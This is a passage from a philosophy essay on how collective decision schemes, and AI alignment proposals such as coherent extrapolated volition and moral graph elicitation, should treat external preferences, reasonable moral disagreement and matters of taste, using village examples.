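Chang, borrowing from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, justifies excluding a preference on the grounds that it has "no claim on us", even if satisfying it would be good for the person who has it. Opponents of the dogfights could agree, because their own satisfaction isn't why they want the fights to stop. Their objection combines a wish with an argument that the fights wrong the dogs. A scheme can reasonably ignore the wish, for the same reason that the association shouldn't treat an opponent's conclusion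 about cockfighting as one more unsatisfied desire. But if nobody considers the argument either, the scheme has also excluded a reason to stop the fights.

It can also be hard to tell whose life a preference concerns. Chang and Dworkin both allow that people's wish not to encounter pornography may justify limits on its public display, provided the wish is about what they want to experience themselves and not about how others should live. A mourner could say something similar about white clothes: "I don't mind what you wear at home, but I want to grieve among people in black." If 2 of the 2.5 units that each of the sixty loses are of this kind, their losses total 120 and cancel the forty's gains. If the figure is 2.1, their losses total 126 and black wins by 6.

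To get the right result, the association would need to divide each person's discomfort into the two kinds, and most people couldn't do that even for themselves. Dworkin thought that votes don't show which part of a preference is external, and he defended rights partly as a remedy for this. Goodin argues that people who take part in collective decisions tend to suppress their selfish preferences and express their ethical ones. Anthropologists observing village meetings in Thailand found that people often voted on public works differently from how they had said they would, because community values became more important during the discussion. If Goodin is right, the problem is worse, because votes contain an unusually large share of the external preferences Dworkin wanted to leave out.

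### The prude, the lewd reader and one copy of a book

Even when everybody agrees about which choices belong to whom, protecting those choices can conflict with the weak Pareto principle, which hardly anyone rejects. This principle holds that if everyone prefers one outcome to another, the first is better for society. The economist Amartya Sen showed the conflict in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He begins with choices such as the colour of your walls and whether you sleep on your back or your belly. In Sen's view, society should leave these to you, even if a majority is "nosey enough" to want to decide them.

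In Sen's story there is one copy of D. H. Lawrence's *Lady Chatterley's Lover*, a novel that was the subject of an obscenity trial in London in 1960. Either a prude reads it, or a lewd reader does, or nobody does. They rank the outcomes as follows:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it |
| Lewd reader | The prude reads it | The lewd reader reads it | Nobody reads it |

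The prude would rather suffer through the book than let the lewd reader enjoy it. The lewd reader would like to read it, but would enjoy the prude's discomfort even more. Three steps then lead to a contradiction:

1. If the prude isn't reading the book, whether the lewd reader reads it is the lewd reader's own business. The lewd reader wants to, so "the lewd reader reads it" is better than "nobody reads it".
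2. If the lewd reader isn't reading the book, whether the prude reads it is the prude's own business. The prude doesn't want to, so "nobody reads it" is better than "the prude reads it".
3. Both of them prefer "the prude reads it" to "the lewd reader reads it", so by the Pareto principle it is better.

Each outcome is now worse than one of the others, so society has no best choice. The problem extends beyond this book. According to Sen's theorem, as stated in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no rule for combining preferences can simultaneously accept every possible set of rankings, avoid such cycles, satisfy the weak Pareto principle and respect minimal liberalism. Minimal liberalism requires only that at least two people each have the final say between at least one pair of outcomes.

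A scheme that counted only personal preferences would escape the cycle by giving the book to the lewd reader. But both people would rather the prude read it. Excluding preferences about other people's lives can therefore lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than an available alternative.

Sen concluded that the Pareto principle shouldn't always prevail, even though it rests on unanimity. If two people agree only because each wants to interfere with the other, a scheme may sometimes overrule them. The philosopher Robert Nozick went further and removed rights from the ranking. On his view, people exercise their rights first, which fixes some features of the world, and society may choose only among the possibilities that remain.

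Another philosopher, Allan Gibbard, kept the Pareto principle and made rights tradable. The prude could promise to read the book if the lewd reader promised not to, and both would be better off by their own standards. Chang supports this solution because freedom to make contracts is a liberal value. Sen replied that such a contract would be hard to enforce, because the lewd reader can't make sure the prude really reads the book. He added that someone with liberal principles might refuse to sign. Chang answers that a trade can be desirable even if it is hard to enforce, and that if one party refuses after considering everything, the two no longer agree and the Pareto principle doesn't apply.

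A related solution relies on property. Schwartz, in *Lady Chatterley's Lover or the Poverty of Social Choice*, supposes that the lewd reader owns the only copy of the book. The prude could buy it at a price high enough to make up for the lewd reader's lost entertainment, then keep it locked up unread, which is the prude's first choice.

Trading would change the result at the village ceremony too. Suppose satisfaction can be bought at a fixed price and the forty have a right to wear white. If each of the sixty pays 2.2 units, the village collects 132 and can give each of the forty 3.3 for wearing black. Everyone is then 0.3 better off than if the forty had worn white. Perhaps that is fine, as long as the forty are free to refuse.

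If the opponents of dogfighting bought off the spectators on the same terms, the dogs would be safe only while the opponents could afford it. The opponents would also be paying people to stop doing something that, in the opponents' view, nobody has a right to do. Tradable rights help when only the people who hold them have something at stake.

The paradox also disappears if people have no meddlesome preferences, because minimal liberalism then doesn't conflict with the weak Pareto principle. Sen wrote that the final guarantee of individual freedom lies in values that respect other people's privacy and personal choices. That may be good advice for a society, but someone designing a way to aggregate preferences has to take them as they are. Other critics dispute Sen's definition of a right as control over part of society's ranking. Mapping Ignorance reports a proof by the philosopher Hun Chung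 that the conflict can return even if the theory lets people describe the same events differently, a change that some had hoped would soften it.

Chang combines these ideas into a rule for aggregation. If everyone prefers one outcome to another, the scheme should count all their reasons, including external preferences. If they disagree, it should ignore external preferences, because counting them would require some people to make a sacrifice so that others can have their way. The legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell found it odd that a trivial change could switch the scheme from one method to the other. Suppose a reform benefits everyone, though one person gains only a penny. Support for it is unanimous, but if that person loses a penny instead, the scheme has to examine people's motives. Chang answers that the two reforms are different because only the second imposes a loss on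 somebody. That seems right, but thousands of people will hardly ever be unanimous, so in practice a scheme of that size would nearly always ignore external preferences.

### Wanting a chicken dinner

Keith Graham (2000), in *Are All Preferences Nosy?*, questions whether external preferences differ enough from others to deserve this treatment. He holds that the moral significance of an action includes what has to happen to make it possible, as well as what it causes, and he extends this point to preferences. In his view, the case for excluding nosy preferences can't rest only on rights and intentions. It must also appeal to the consequences of acting on those preferences. But then every other preference will also have some of the features that make nosy preferences objectionable.

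At the village dinners, a villager who votes for the grill because she likes chicken has a personal preference, though she may never think about the bird that somebody has to raise and kill for her meal. An opponent of the cockfights has an external preference, and it would keep birds alive. If the association counts the first preference and ignores the second because only the second is about others, it sorts them by what the villagers are thinking of rather than by how each preference affects the birds.

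Chang considers a similar point by Kaplow and Shavell, who observe that almost any taste can affect third parties. For instance, people who enjoy music give an advantage to anyone born with musical talent. Chang replies that this advantage is incidental, whereas someone with a racist preference wants particular people to be disadvantaged. This difference is real, and it explains why counting the racist preference would be insulting. But the chicken is harmed just as much when its death is incidental to someone's dinner. If a scheme is meant not to abandon victims, it has to count harms that nobody intends.

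Graham's argument shows that a scheme has to account for the size and kind of a preference's effects on others, and can't rely on whether the preference mentions other people. It doesn't show that all preferences deserve the same treatment, since wearing white to a funeral affects others much less than running a slaughterhouse does.

### Who counts as affected?

This brings back the question of what makes a choice self-regarding. If it means that the choice affects nobody else, no choices are self-regarding, because every action has some effect on other people. Mill's Victorian critic James Fitzjames Stephen made this objection, and Goodin agrees with it. According to Goodin, Mill was instead concerned with actions that damage certain interests of other people, namely those that "ought to be considered as rights". But if we need a list of rights to identify private choices, we can't use the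 privacy of those choices to justify the rights.

A narrower definition would count only material effects, such as injury or loss of property. Goodin sees no reason to protect people's material interests but not equally important symbolic ones, such as their self-respect. At a funeral, nearly everything at stake is symbolic. If the association ignored symbolic interests, it would have no reason to care about the discomfort of the sixty, or about whether the forty could mourn in their families' colour.

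Defining the term by what a preference is about requires specifying what counts as a "good", which Chang notes Dworkin never did. If the company of people dressed in black is a good, then wanting it is a personal preference, and almost any external preference can be restated this way. The definition also depends on who counts as another person. A spectator's wish to watch two dogs fight is personal if dogs count as equipment, and external if they count as individuals with lives of their own.

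Two people can both fully accept Mill's principle and still disagree about abortion, because only one of them thinks a fetus is somebody whom others can harm. The other thinks the decision concerns only the woman's own life. The principle can't settle which of them is right, because each has to decide whether a fetus is somebody who can be harmed before applying it.

A designer therefore can't define "self-regarding" without some moral view about who counts and which of their interests matter. The idea can still be useful, because people who disagree about how to live can often agree about who counts. Arrow's example of a landowner who disliked both factory smoke and heathenism in Central Africa is a fairly easy case. The smoke reaches the landowner's lungs, while the heathens' worship affects him only through his opinion of it. People of very different religions could accept that distinction.

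A scheme could have people say on whose behalf they hold a preference about how others live. If a villager objects to white clothes only because he dislikes them, the association can ignore the objection and leave the choice to each mourner. An opponent of the dogfights will name the dogs, and the association then has to consider whether the fights wrong them, however many people object. Some villagers may also object to white clothes on behalf of someone without a vote, saying that white insults the dead.

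## Are some moral disagreements reasonable without being matters of taste?

Some disputes persist even when everybody agrees about who is affected and how much. Suppose the village association also runs a secondary school with ten places, and a hundred children sit the entrance exam. Thirty have parents who can afford private lessons to prepare them. If the association allows the lessons, those thirty children will win eight places and the other seventy will win two, so a child's chance is 27 percent with lessons and 3 percent without. If it bans the lessons, every child has a 10 percent chance.

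Sixty members would allow the lessons, because parents should be free to spend their own money on their children's education. Forty would ban them, because no child should miss out for having poor parents. Both groups accept the figures and think that freedom and equal chances matter, but they disagree about which matters more here.

This doesn't look like a matter of taste, because someone owes a justification to a child whose chance is 3 percent, whereas nobody owes the noodle-eaters one for liking the grill. But the question may not have a single right answer, even if it is decided on its merits. If it doesn't, a scheme needs a third category for disagreements that are reasonable but not trivial.

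### Several values and no common scale

The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that many moral conflicts were like this. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he argued for value pluralism, the view that there are several real values, including liberty and equality, that can conflict and don't reduce to one another. Someone may be right to give up some liberty to reduce inequality, but they have still lost that liberty, and Berlin thought it was a confusion to call the result a higher kind of freedom. He did not always put liberty first. According to Contemporary Thinkers, he quoted the historian R. H. Tawney's line "Freedom for the pike is death for the minnows" and ranked adequate food, health and security above liberty.

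Pluralists often add that some options are *incommensurable*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* calls two options incommensurable when neither is better and they aren't equally good. Pluralism alone doesn't guarantee that such options exist. If one unit of equality were always worth two of liberty, every conflict between the two values would still have an exact answer. A sense of loss doesn't prove incommensurability either. Someone who chooses two scoops of vanilla ice cream over one of chocolate may miss the chocolate, even if they clearly prefer the vanilla.

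Berlin denied that this made him a relativist. He thought people on both sides could recognise freedom and equal chances as worth having, and that anyone who saw no value in either was missing something. In a late essay, *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, he described relativism as the attitude of someone who prefers coffee, meets someone who prefers champagne, and thinks there is no more to be said.

Metaethical pluralism is a finding about which moral claims people treat as objective, not about how many values they believe in. A Princeton student who called bank robbery objectively wrong and abortion a matter of opinion might have believed in only one value, such as happiness, while someone who believes in a dozen values might think that every moral claim is objectively true or false.

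### The small-improvement argument

The best-known argument for incommensurability is about small improvements. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), the philosopher Ruth Chang asks us to imagine a choice between a career as a corporate lawyer and one as a philosopher, where neither seems better. If the lawyer's salary rises by $1,000, the legal career is slightly better than before, but it still doesn't seem better than the philosophical one. If the two careers had been exactly equal, the extra money would have made the legal career better. So the original legal career was not better than, worse than, or equal to the philosophical one.

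Chang gives two examples to answer the sceptic who says that one career really is better and we just can't tell which. In the first, you may judge that neither a cup of coffee nor a cup of jasmine tea tastes better to you, and that a slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first jasmine but not better than the coffee. It is hard to see what fact about your own taste you could be missing. For questions where people lack the authority they have over their own tastes, Chang describes a hiring committee that has studied two philosophers' work thoroughly and concludes that neither shows more talent. The committee has positive evidence for that conclusion, so it isn't simply uncertain.

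Chang holds that such options can be compared and are *on a par*, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal. Chang argues for comparability using the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. In a long imaginary line of sculptors starting with Michelangelo, each is slightly worse than the one before in one respect, and the last is so bad that Mozart is plainly more creative. Mozart is therefore comparable with the last sculptor. One small step shouldn't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so he must be comparable with Michelangelo too.

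Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, objects that this argument relies on the vagueness of "comparable with". If so, it resembles the old puzzle in which removing one hair never makes a man bald, so no man is ever bald. Other philosophers, notably John Broome, think vagueness also explains the original cases, because "better than" has borderline cases, as "bald" does.

We probably don't need to settle this to design an aggregation scheme, because on either view it would be a mistake to report that one career was slightly better. But parity can't distinguish moral disagreements from matters of taste, because Chang's coffee and tea are on a par, and the choice between them is clearly a matter of taste.

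Parity helps explain how people can rank real values differently without anyone being confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an account by Wlodek Rabinowicz on which one option is better than another if reason requires everyone to prefer it. Two options are on a par if reason permits a person to prefer either. Supporters and opponents of the lessons might then both have permissible preferences, but a villager who preferred to admit only red-haired children would not.

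### What one scale would hide

Many schemes give every option a single number. Two numbers are always either equal or unequal, so these schemes cannot represent parity. Chang concludes that standard utility functions may be unable to model rational preferences.

Suppose the villagers agree on how each school policy scores, from 0 to 10, on freedom and on equal chances. The sixty give freedom 60 percent of the weight, and the forty give it 45 percent.

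| Policy | Freedom | Equal chances | Total for the sixty | Total for the forty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow lessons | 8 | 3 | 6.0 | 5.25 |
| Ban lessons | 4 | 8 | 5.6 | 6.2 |
| Allow lessons, and tax members to provide them free to the other children | 7 | 7 | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| Ban lessons and all study at home | 1 | 8 | 3.8 | 4.85 |

In a vote between the first two policies, the lessons win by sixty to forty. But if the association averages everyone's weights, freedom gets 54 percent of the weight and the ban wins by 5.84 to 5.70. If a small scholarship then raised the lessons' score for equal chances from 3 to 3.5, the lessons would win on the averaged weights too, by 5.93 to 5.84, even though no villager had changed sides.

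The association could instead call one policy better than another only if it scores higher on every weighting that a reasonable member holds. By that rule, free lessons for the other children are better than anything else in the table, and the association can rule out banning study at home without a vote, because it comes last on both weightings. If the village can't afford the free lessons, the rule doesn't rank allowing lessons against banning them, so the association needs a fair procedure, such as a vote, to choose between the two.

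The association shouldn't hold that vote too often, though. If two policies are on a par, it can permissibly swap the lessons for a ban that is run slightly badly, and a year later swap the ban for a worse version of the lessons. Each step is defensible, but the village ends up with worse lessons than it had at the start. The Stanford Encyclopedia describes the same problem for a person who keeps changing careers. Chang's solution is that people can commit to one of two options on a par, which gives them a reason to stick with it.

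Some values may not belong in such a table. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz considers someone who is offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. People usually react with indignation, and Raz thinks that having companionship requires refusing to put a price on it. A villager whose neighbours offered to pay for black clothes at the ceremony might feel the same about mourning. Chang objects that this makes incommensurability depend on which social conventions people take part in.

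### Rawls and the burdens of judgement

Informed people might never agree about the lessons even if the question had an exact answer. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), the political philosopher John Rawls listed reasons for such disagreement, which he called the *burdens of judgement*. Evidence is often complex and conflicting, as it may be on whether the lessons teach children anything besides the exam. People who agree about which considerations are relevant can still weigh them differently. Concepts like "a fair chance" are vague. People's experience of life affects how they weigh values, and experiences differ widely in a modern society. Serious moral considerations often support both sides, and no set of institutions has room for every value.

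People can disagree in these ways without being stupid or selfish. Rawls concluded that people who are free to think for themselves will always hold conflicting but reasonable views, which he called the fact of reasonable pluralism. Reasonable people, in his sense, offer fair terms of cooperation and keep to them if others do. They also accept the burdens of judgement, and so won't use political power to enforce their whole philosophy or religion on people who reasonably reject it.

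Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, applied this idea to AI alignment, the project of making AI systems act according to human values. He doesn't think the main moral task of alignment is to find the true moral theory. In his view, each of the leading Western theories either has strongly counterintuitive implications or leaves too much open. Even someone who had found the true theory probably couldn't persuade everybody else by evidence and reason alone, so building it into a powerful technology would mean imposing it on them. Spreading one's confidence across several theories doesn't solve this problem, because other people may reasonably spread theirs differently.

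Gabriel therefore looks for principles that people with different moral beliefs could all accept as fair, and considers three ways to find them. The first is what Rawls called an overlapping consensus, in which people endorse the same principles for different reasons. Human rights are the most promising candidate, since some people support them out of a belief that life is sacred and others because they promote welfare. But agreement can be merely verbal. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics, which found that they converged on five principles, including "justice and fairness", but disagreed substantially about what those principles meant. Similarly, everyone in the village could endorse fairness and still divide sixty to forty on the lessons.

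A second way is Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own position in society or their own moral beliefs. Behind the veil, a villager's child has a 10 percent chance of a place under either policy, because there are ten places and a hundred children. With lessons, though, the child may turn out to be one of the seventy whose chance is 3 percent. Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested a version of this in five studies with 2,508 participants. People who didn't know their position chose principles that prioritise the worst-off more often than people who did, and were more likely to endorse their choice on reflection. This suggests that the veil reduces self-interest, but it didn't make participants unanimous. The veil also does nothing for the birds in the barn unless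 the people behind it have to consider that they might be one of the birds.

Gabriel's third way is to combine people's views using social choice theory, which brings back the question of which views to count and how.

### Alignment as the fair treatment of claims

In *A Matter of Principle?*, Gabriel and Keeling (2025) develop the approach by criticising two popular answers to what AI should be aligned with: human intentions, and the standard of being helpful, honest and harmless. Suppose a parent asks an AI system to write their child's entrance essay. A system that follows the parent's intentions writes it. A system that aims to be helpful, honest and harmless gets conflicting guidance, because helping this child slightly harms the other ninety-nine applicants.

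Gabriel and Keeling think that both answers are incomplete in this way and also rest on the wrong kind of justification, because neither adequately addresses the need to justify a system's behavior to the people it affects, who hold different beliefs about value. They propose using fair processes to select principles for AI, then aligning systems with whatever principles result. They argue that such principles can be publicly justified, cover every case and vary with the context.

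Fair treatment needn't mean equal treatment. AI & Humanity Lab's *The Fair Treatment of Unequal Claims*, the abstract of a talk, draws on Broome's theory that fairness requires respecting claims in proportion to their strength. If two people enter a lottery for one school place, the one with twice as strong a claim could get a two-thirds chance. Weighing claims is better than counting preferences, because a poor child's claim to a fair chance doesn't shrink when more villagers want private lessons. But somebody has to judge how strong each claim is, and the sixty and the forty would probably judge differently.

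Another question is whom one has to convince. One person can work out a *political* justification alone, or argue it with the people affected, who can answer back. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) traces this distinction to the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who favoured actual discussion. The birds could not take part in any discussion, so somebody would have to speak for them.

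### Who counts as reasonable?

*Justice After Identity* (2026) holds that moral alignment requires a procedure for "distinguishing legitimate pluralism from preventable harm". The word "reasonable" is supposed to draw much of that distinction, and some designers now apply it to the range of answers a language model may give.

If being reasonable only means being informed, sincere and consistent, a well-read racist can qualify. To avoid this, Schuster and Kilov (2025), in *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment*, count a disagreement as reasonable if both sides' moral worldviews are coherent and compatible with basic liberal values, such as respect for individual rights and tolerance of different ways of life. In their example, people can reasonably disagree about whether a self-driving car should protect younger people at the expense of older ones. This condition excludes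 the racist, but it relies on a moral judgement to do so. Gabriel likewise asks whether a system that learns values from human behaviour should ignore people who are "unreasonable", and offers fundamentalists as the example, which many devout people would see as a judgement on their religion.

The category can rely on a moral assumption, as long as that assumption doesn't decide the dispute being classified. Both sides in the dispute over lessons respect individual rights and offer each other fair terms, so we can call both reasonable without knowing who is right. The same is true of the dispute over self-driving cars.

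The assumption causes more trouble when people disagree about who is entitled to fair terms. A slaveholder might have treated everyone he regarded as a fellow citizen fairly. He was unreasonable only if he owed the same to the people he enslaved, which he denied. Rawls ran into a similar problem in a footnote to *Political Liberalism*, where he wrote that any reasonable balance of the relevant political values would give women a qualified right to abortion in the first three months. Many readers took this as an argument that opponents of the right were unreasonable. Rawls later replied that the footnote expressed his opinion and was not an argument.

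"Reasonable" is too generous a word for the disagreement about cockfights. The sixty and the forty can be perfectly fair to one another, which makes their disagreement reasonable by Rawls's test, but that test doesn't cover how anyone treats the birds.

Some people also reject the liberal starting point. In *some notes on value alignment*, Bashir worries that fair procedures may not be neutral ground for people whose fundamental commitments are incommensurable. One of Bashir's examples is the Chinese idea of *tianxia*, which holds that a government's legitimacy comes from its alignment with the cosmos rather than from fair procedure. A thoughtful and kind person could hold that view and see no reason to accept a result just because the process was fair.

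### Can reasonable people be wrong?

Moral objectivists, or realists, can accept everything Rawls says about why people disagree and still deny that it determines how a scheme should handle the disagreement. They can say that being reasonable may excuse a person's mistake but doesn't justify a policy based on it. Two careful doctors may disagree about a diagnosis, for example, and a patient can die from a reasonable mistake. Similarly, if the cockfights are wrong, the birds still suffer just as much when their owners are sincere and well informed.

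Pluralists have two replies. The first is that some disputes have no mistake to find. If allowing the lessons and banning them are on a par, someone who insists that one is better has the moral facts wrong. An objectivist can accept this, because it is a claim about what the moral facts are. But this reply covers only disputes in which the options are on a par, and opponents of cockfighting don't think the spectators' fun is on a par with the birds' lives.

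Rawls and Gabriel can instead concede that one side may be wrong. Suppose three equally thoughtful designers hold incompatible moral theories and each is sure of being right. At most one of them is, so if each were equally likely to be chosen, a policy of letting confident designers impose their views would impose a false theory at least two-thirds of the time. People who lose an election can accept the result while thinking it mistaken. Schuster and Kilov argue that a fair alignment process could similarly give people a political reason to accept an AI system's decisions, although they think current methods don't.

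The objectivist can answer that "don't impose your views on reasonable people" is itself a moral principle, and that some reasonable people reject it. If it binds them anyway, then at least one moral truth holds without everyone's agreement, and perhaps the wrongness of cruelty does too. This seems correct, and a pluralist does better to admit it and defend the principle as true. But the principle is about how people should treat one another when they disagree. It fits the school case much better than the barn case, because parents who lose the school vote can speak for their children and try again next year.

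## Would reflection, or the origin of a value, show which disagreements are parochial?

Parents who lose the school vote can spend the next year trying to persuade their neighbours, but they wouldn't spend a year trying to persuade a neighbour to like noodles. Perhaps a scheme could use that difference by sorting disagreements according to whether they would end if everyone involved knew more and thought for longer. If the two sides would come to agree, there was something for them to find out, and the scheme should be designed to find it too. If they would never agree, the scheme could treat the matter as one of taste.

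Another test is based on where a value came from. Suppose the sixty villagers who want black at the ceremony want it only because their grandparents wore it. Their wish then looks like a *parochial value*, one that people hold because of local habit or upbringing and that gives outsiders no reason to share it. If a scheme could identify parochial values from their causes, it could set them aside without anyone having to decide how people should mourn.

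### Coherent extrapolated volition

The best-known proposal in AI alignment that relies on reflection is coherent extrapolated volition, which Yudkowsky (2004) introduces with an example. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Box B is Fred's *volition*, even though his decision is box A, because he would ask for box B if he knew where the diamond was.

For humanity as a whole, a superintelligent AI would predict what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and "had grown up farther together". The condition about who people wish they were excludes desires they would disown. If Fred hates Steve and wants to kill him, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow his hatred, then helping Fred doesn't include killing Steve. Growing up together matters because people change their minds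 by talking to one another, so the AI has to predict those conversations too.

The AI would act where these extrapolated wishes converge and leave options open where they don't. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example that nearly everyone, however well informed, would want not to be turned into paperclips by a runaway machine, but people would probably still like different pizza toppings. The AI should therefore prevent the paperclip outcome and not interfere with people's choice of toppings. This division is close to the one between substantive disagreements and matters of taste, and the designer doesn't need to list which topics belong on each side.

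Convergence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as how many people hold them. Yudkowsky suggests that a strong, clear preference held by 10 percent of humanity might cancel a weak, confused one held by 60 percent. He also suggests that preventing something should take less agreement than bringing it about, and that the AI should be more cautious the harder it would be to explain a predicted wish to the people who supposedly have it. But in the same paper he doubts that these rules should be built into the starting design, because they might make it too hard for people to replace the design with a better one.

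Reflection could settle some of the village's disputes. Arbital describes someone who wants to outlaw green shoes and believes they are motivated purely by goodness. If this person could see a printout of all their emotions, they would find a lot of bitterness towards people who wear green shoes, and would change their mind. Some of the villagers who want to forbid white might make the same discovery. The association could then drop their demand without a rule against external preferences, because they would drop it themselves.

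### Asking people which values are wiser

Nobody can calculate anyone's extrapolated volition. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, also object that the proposal treats people as black boxes, whose wishes an AI has to guess from outside. They tried to get something similar by asking living people, in a process they call moral graph elicitation.

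Each participant first picks one of several difficult questions that a user might ask a chatbot. In one, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks for advice. A chatbot built on GPT-4 then interviews the participant about what the reply should take into account. If the participant answers with a slogan, the chatbot asks what good the slogan protects, or about a time when the participant acted on it. The aim is to find out what the participant pays attention to when making this kind of choice.

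The software condenses the answers into a *values card*, with a title and a short list of things to attend to. The card leaves out considerations that matter only as a means to something else. For example, someone choosing a restaurant for a reunion with an old friend needs one that is open, but the card would include only the wish for a place that allows an intimate conversation.

Participants then compare pairs of cards. GPT-4 writes a short story about someone who moves from one value to another in a particular situation, and participants say whether the person became wiser. Here, becoming wiser means that the new value clarifies what mattered about the old one, or balances it against something else that matters, so that the person no longer needs the old value in that situation. If a majority agrees that the person became wiser, the graph gets an arrow from the old value to the new one.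 In the village, a card about mourning together and a card about honouring one's family might both have arrows to a third, about letting each family grieve in a way the others can recognise.

To find the wisest values, Klingefjord and colleagues use PageRank, the method Google developed for ranking web pages. Each value passes part of its score to the values judged wiser than it. Suppose there are only three values, and participants judge A wiser than B and D wiser than A. With PageRank's usual settings, D gets about 47 percent of the total score, A 34 percent and B 18 percent. D comes first even though nobody compared it with B, so the method assumes that gains in wisdom add up along a chain.

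Klingefjord and colleagues tried the process on 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. The questions concerned abortion, a child who wouldn't do his homework, and the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Participants took a median of 15 minutes, and 97 percent arrived at a values card. The graph had 85 distinct values and 100 arrows. About 89 percent of participants felt well represented. After seeing one value that others considered wiser than theirs and one that others considered less wise, 89 percent thought their own value's position was fair.

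The process also seemed to identify relevant experience without anyone defining it in advance. Participants in 60 conversations about abortion said they had had an abortion or considered one, and the value they expressed most often was "Informed Autonomy". As more people took part, this value rose to the top of the PageRank scores but slipped slightly in the ranking by direct votes alone.

This much agreement on such topics is impressive, but the process made agreement easier. Participants discussed how a chatbot should answer a frightened girl, and two people can agree on that while one thinks abortion is murder and the other doesn't. When a participant began with "Abortion is murder", the interviewer looked for a more personal value behind the statement. That value may be easier for other people to share, but the graph can't represent the original claim, which was about whether a fetus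 is someone others can harm.

GPT-4's stories also presented each change as a gain in wisdom. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge that a convincing story might sway participants, and that they don't know how much. A good check would be to write an equally persuasive story for the opposite change and see whether participants endorsed that change too. Klingefjord and colleagues also acknowledge that the process may work less well in countries with very different cultures.

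### Moral disputes that last and tastes that converge

The reflection test for telling taste from morality can fail in both directions. First, moral disagreements may survive any amount of thought. The villagers who disagree about private lessons already accept the same facts, and reasonable people can go on weighing freedom and equal chances differently. The two sides of the cockfighting dispute might learn everything about pain in birds and still disagree about how much it matters. Yudkowsky allows that a moral argument might persuade every open-minded listener, but doesn't expect one.

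Moral opinions sometimes move together. Strimling, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Global directions of change in moral norms*, used surveys from 94 societies to see how opinion had changed on 33 issues. They also asked 965 people in Greece and the United States which arguments could support each side. Opinion tended to move towards the side with the better arguments from harm, fairness and liberty, with a correlation of 0.63. For example, the odds that a person thinks homosexuality can be justified have nearly doubled every ten years. Equal rights for immigrants were a clear exception, losing support even though those arguments favour equal rights.

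Strimling and colleagues propose an explanation for this that doesn't require people to be gradually reasoning their way to the truth, though they may be. In their mathematical model, "liberals" respond only to arguments from harm, fairness and liberty, while "conservatives" respond equally to those and to arguments from loyalty, authority and purity. If opinion starts evenly split, the liberals move first, because only one side's arguments work well on them. The conservatives follow, because they now hear that side's arguments more often. Under the same equations, people would all move the other way if some responded only to arguments from loyalty, authority and purity and the rest responded to every kind. In this model, where opinion ends up depends on which arguments people were disposed to find convincing at the start.

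The second problem is that tastes may converge. David Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* (1757) retells a story from *Don Quixote* about two men asked to judge a barrel of wine. Both say it is good, but one notices a slight taste of leather and the other a slight taste of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds an old key on a leather strap. Hume thought the standard of taste was the shared verdict of critics who have sound sense and delicate perception, have practised and made many comparisons, and are free of prejudice.

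Suppose Hume is right, and all hundred villagers would prefer the noodle house after years of training. The reflection test would class the dinner as a substantive disagreement, with the noodle house as the correct answer. But the sixty haven't had the training, and they would enjoy the next dinner less at the noodle house. The association might offer them a tasting course, but it has no reason to overrule them based on what they would like if they were experts.

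Yudkowsky's caution about distant wishes helps a little here. He imagines an 80 percent chance that our very distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. That would be a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, though perhaps a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have. But we can understand a trained palate. A wine lover can explain what a beginner is missing, and the beginner may still prefer lemonade.

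Hume argued that taste has a standard, but he didn't expect critics to agree about everything. He thought some differences in taste were blameless because they came from people's temperaments or from the customs of their age and country. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty and Tacitus at fifty without being wrong either time, and shouldn't mind that princesses in old poems fetch their own water. But Hume thought it a real fault when a poem described vicious conduct without disapproval. He separated harmless customs from morality by asking whether the conduct was vicious, not how long people would go on disagreeing about it.

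### When a moral difference never closes

Yudkowsky's advice to leave options open is sensible for toppings and funeral clothes, but following it on cockfights would give the sixty what they voted for. If the disagreement lasts, the association can conclude that more discussion won't produce a consensus, but it still has to decide what to do with the barn in the meantime.

One possible answer is to let strong objections win. Arbital argues that people who care about animals needn't take control of the AI to protect them. In a future of great abundance, most people would gain little from hurting animals, so even a small group that strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. That may be a good forecast, but the animals' safety would then depend on the majority having little desire to hurt them, and the sixty villagers may love cockfighting.

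Giving extra weight to strong feelings also gives power to anyone who has them. Arbital reports an example from Thomas Cederborg in which 1 percent of people really want to create a hell for everyone else, and hell is a hundred times as bad as the best future is good. If negotiations start from a lottery in which one random person becomes dictator, everyone else has an expected value of 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than if nobody existed. They would therefore rather let the 1 percent have everything in return for a promise not to create hell. Yudkowsky agreed that the example rules out such a lottery as a starting point.

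A convergent majority can be dangerous too. Yudkowsky considers a world in which only 20 percent of people are nice after extrapolation. The other 80 percent might take away the 20 percent's vote, or adopt a rule that lets anybody with a computer create conscious beings and torture them. The victims wouldn't be among the voters, so the rule wouldn't hurt the majority. Yudkowsky would not add a bill of rights to prevent this, because the programmers would be imposing their own morality on everyone and would probably get some of the rights wrong. He would allow at most a "Last Judge" who could look at the outcome and switch the AI off.

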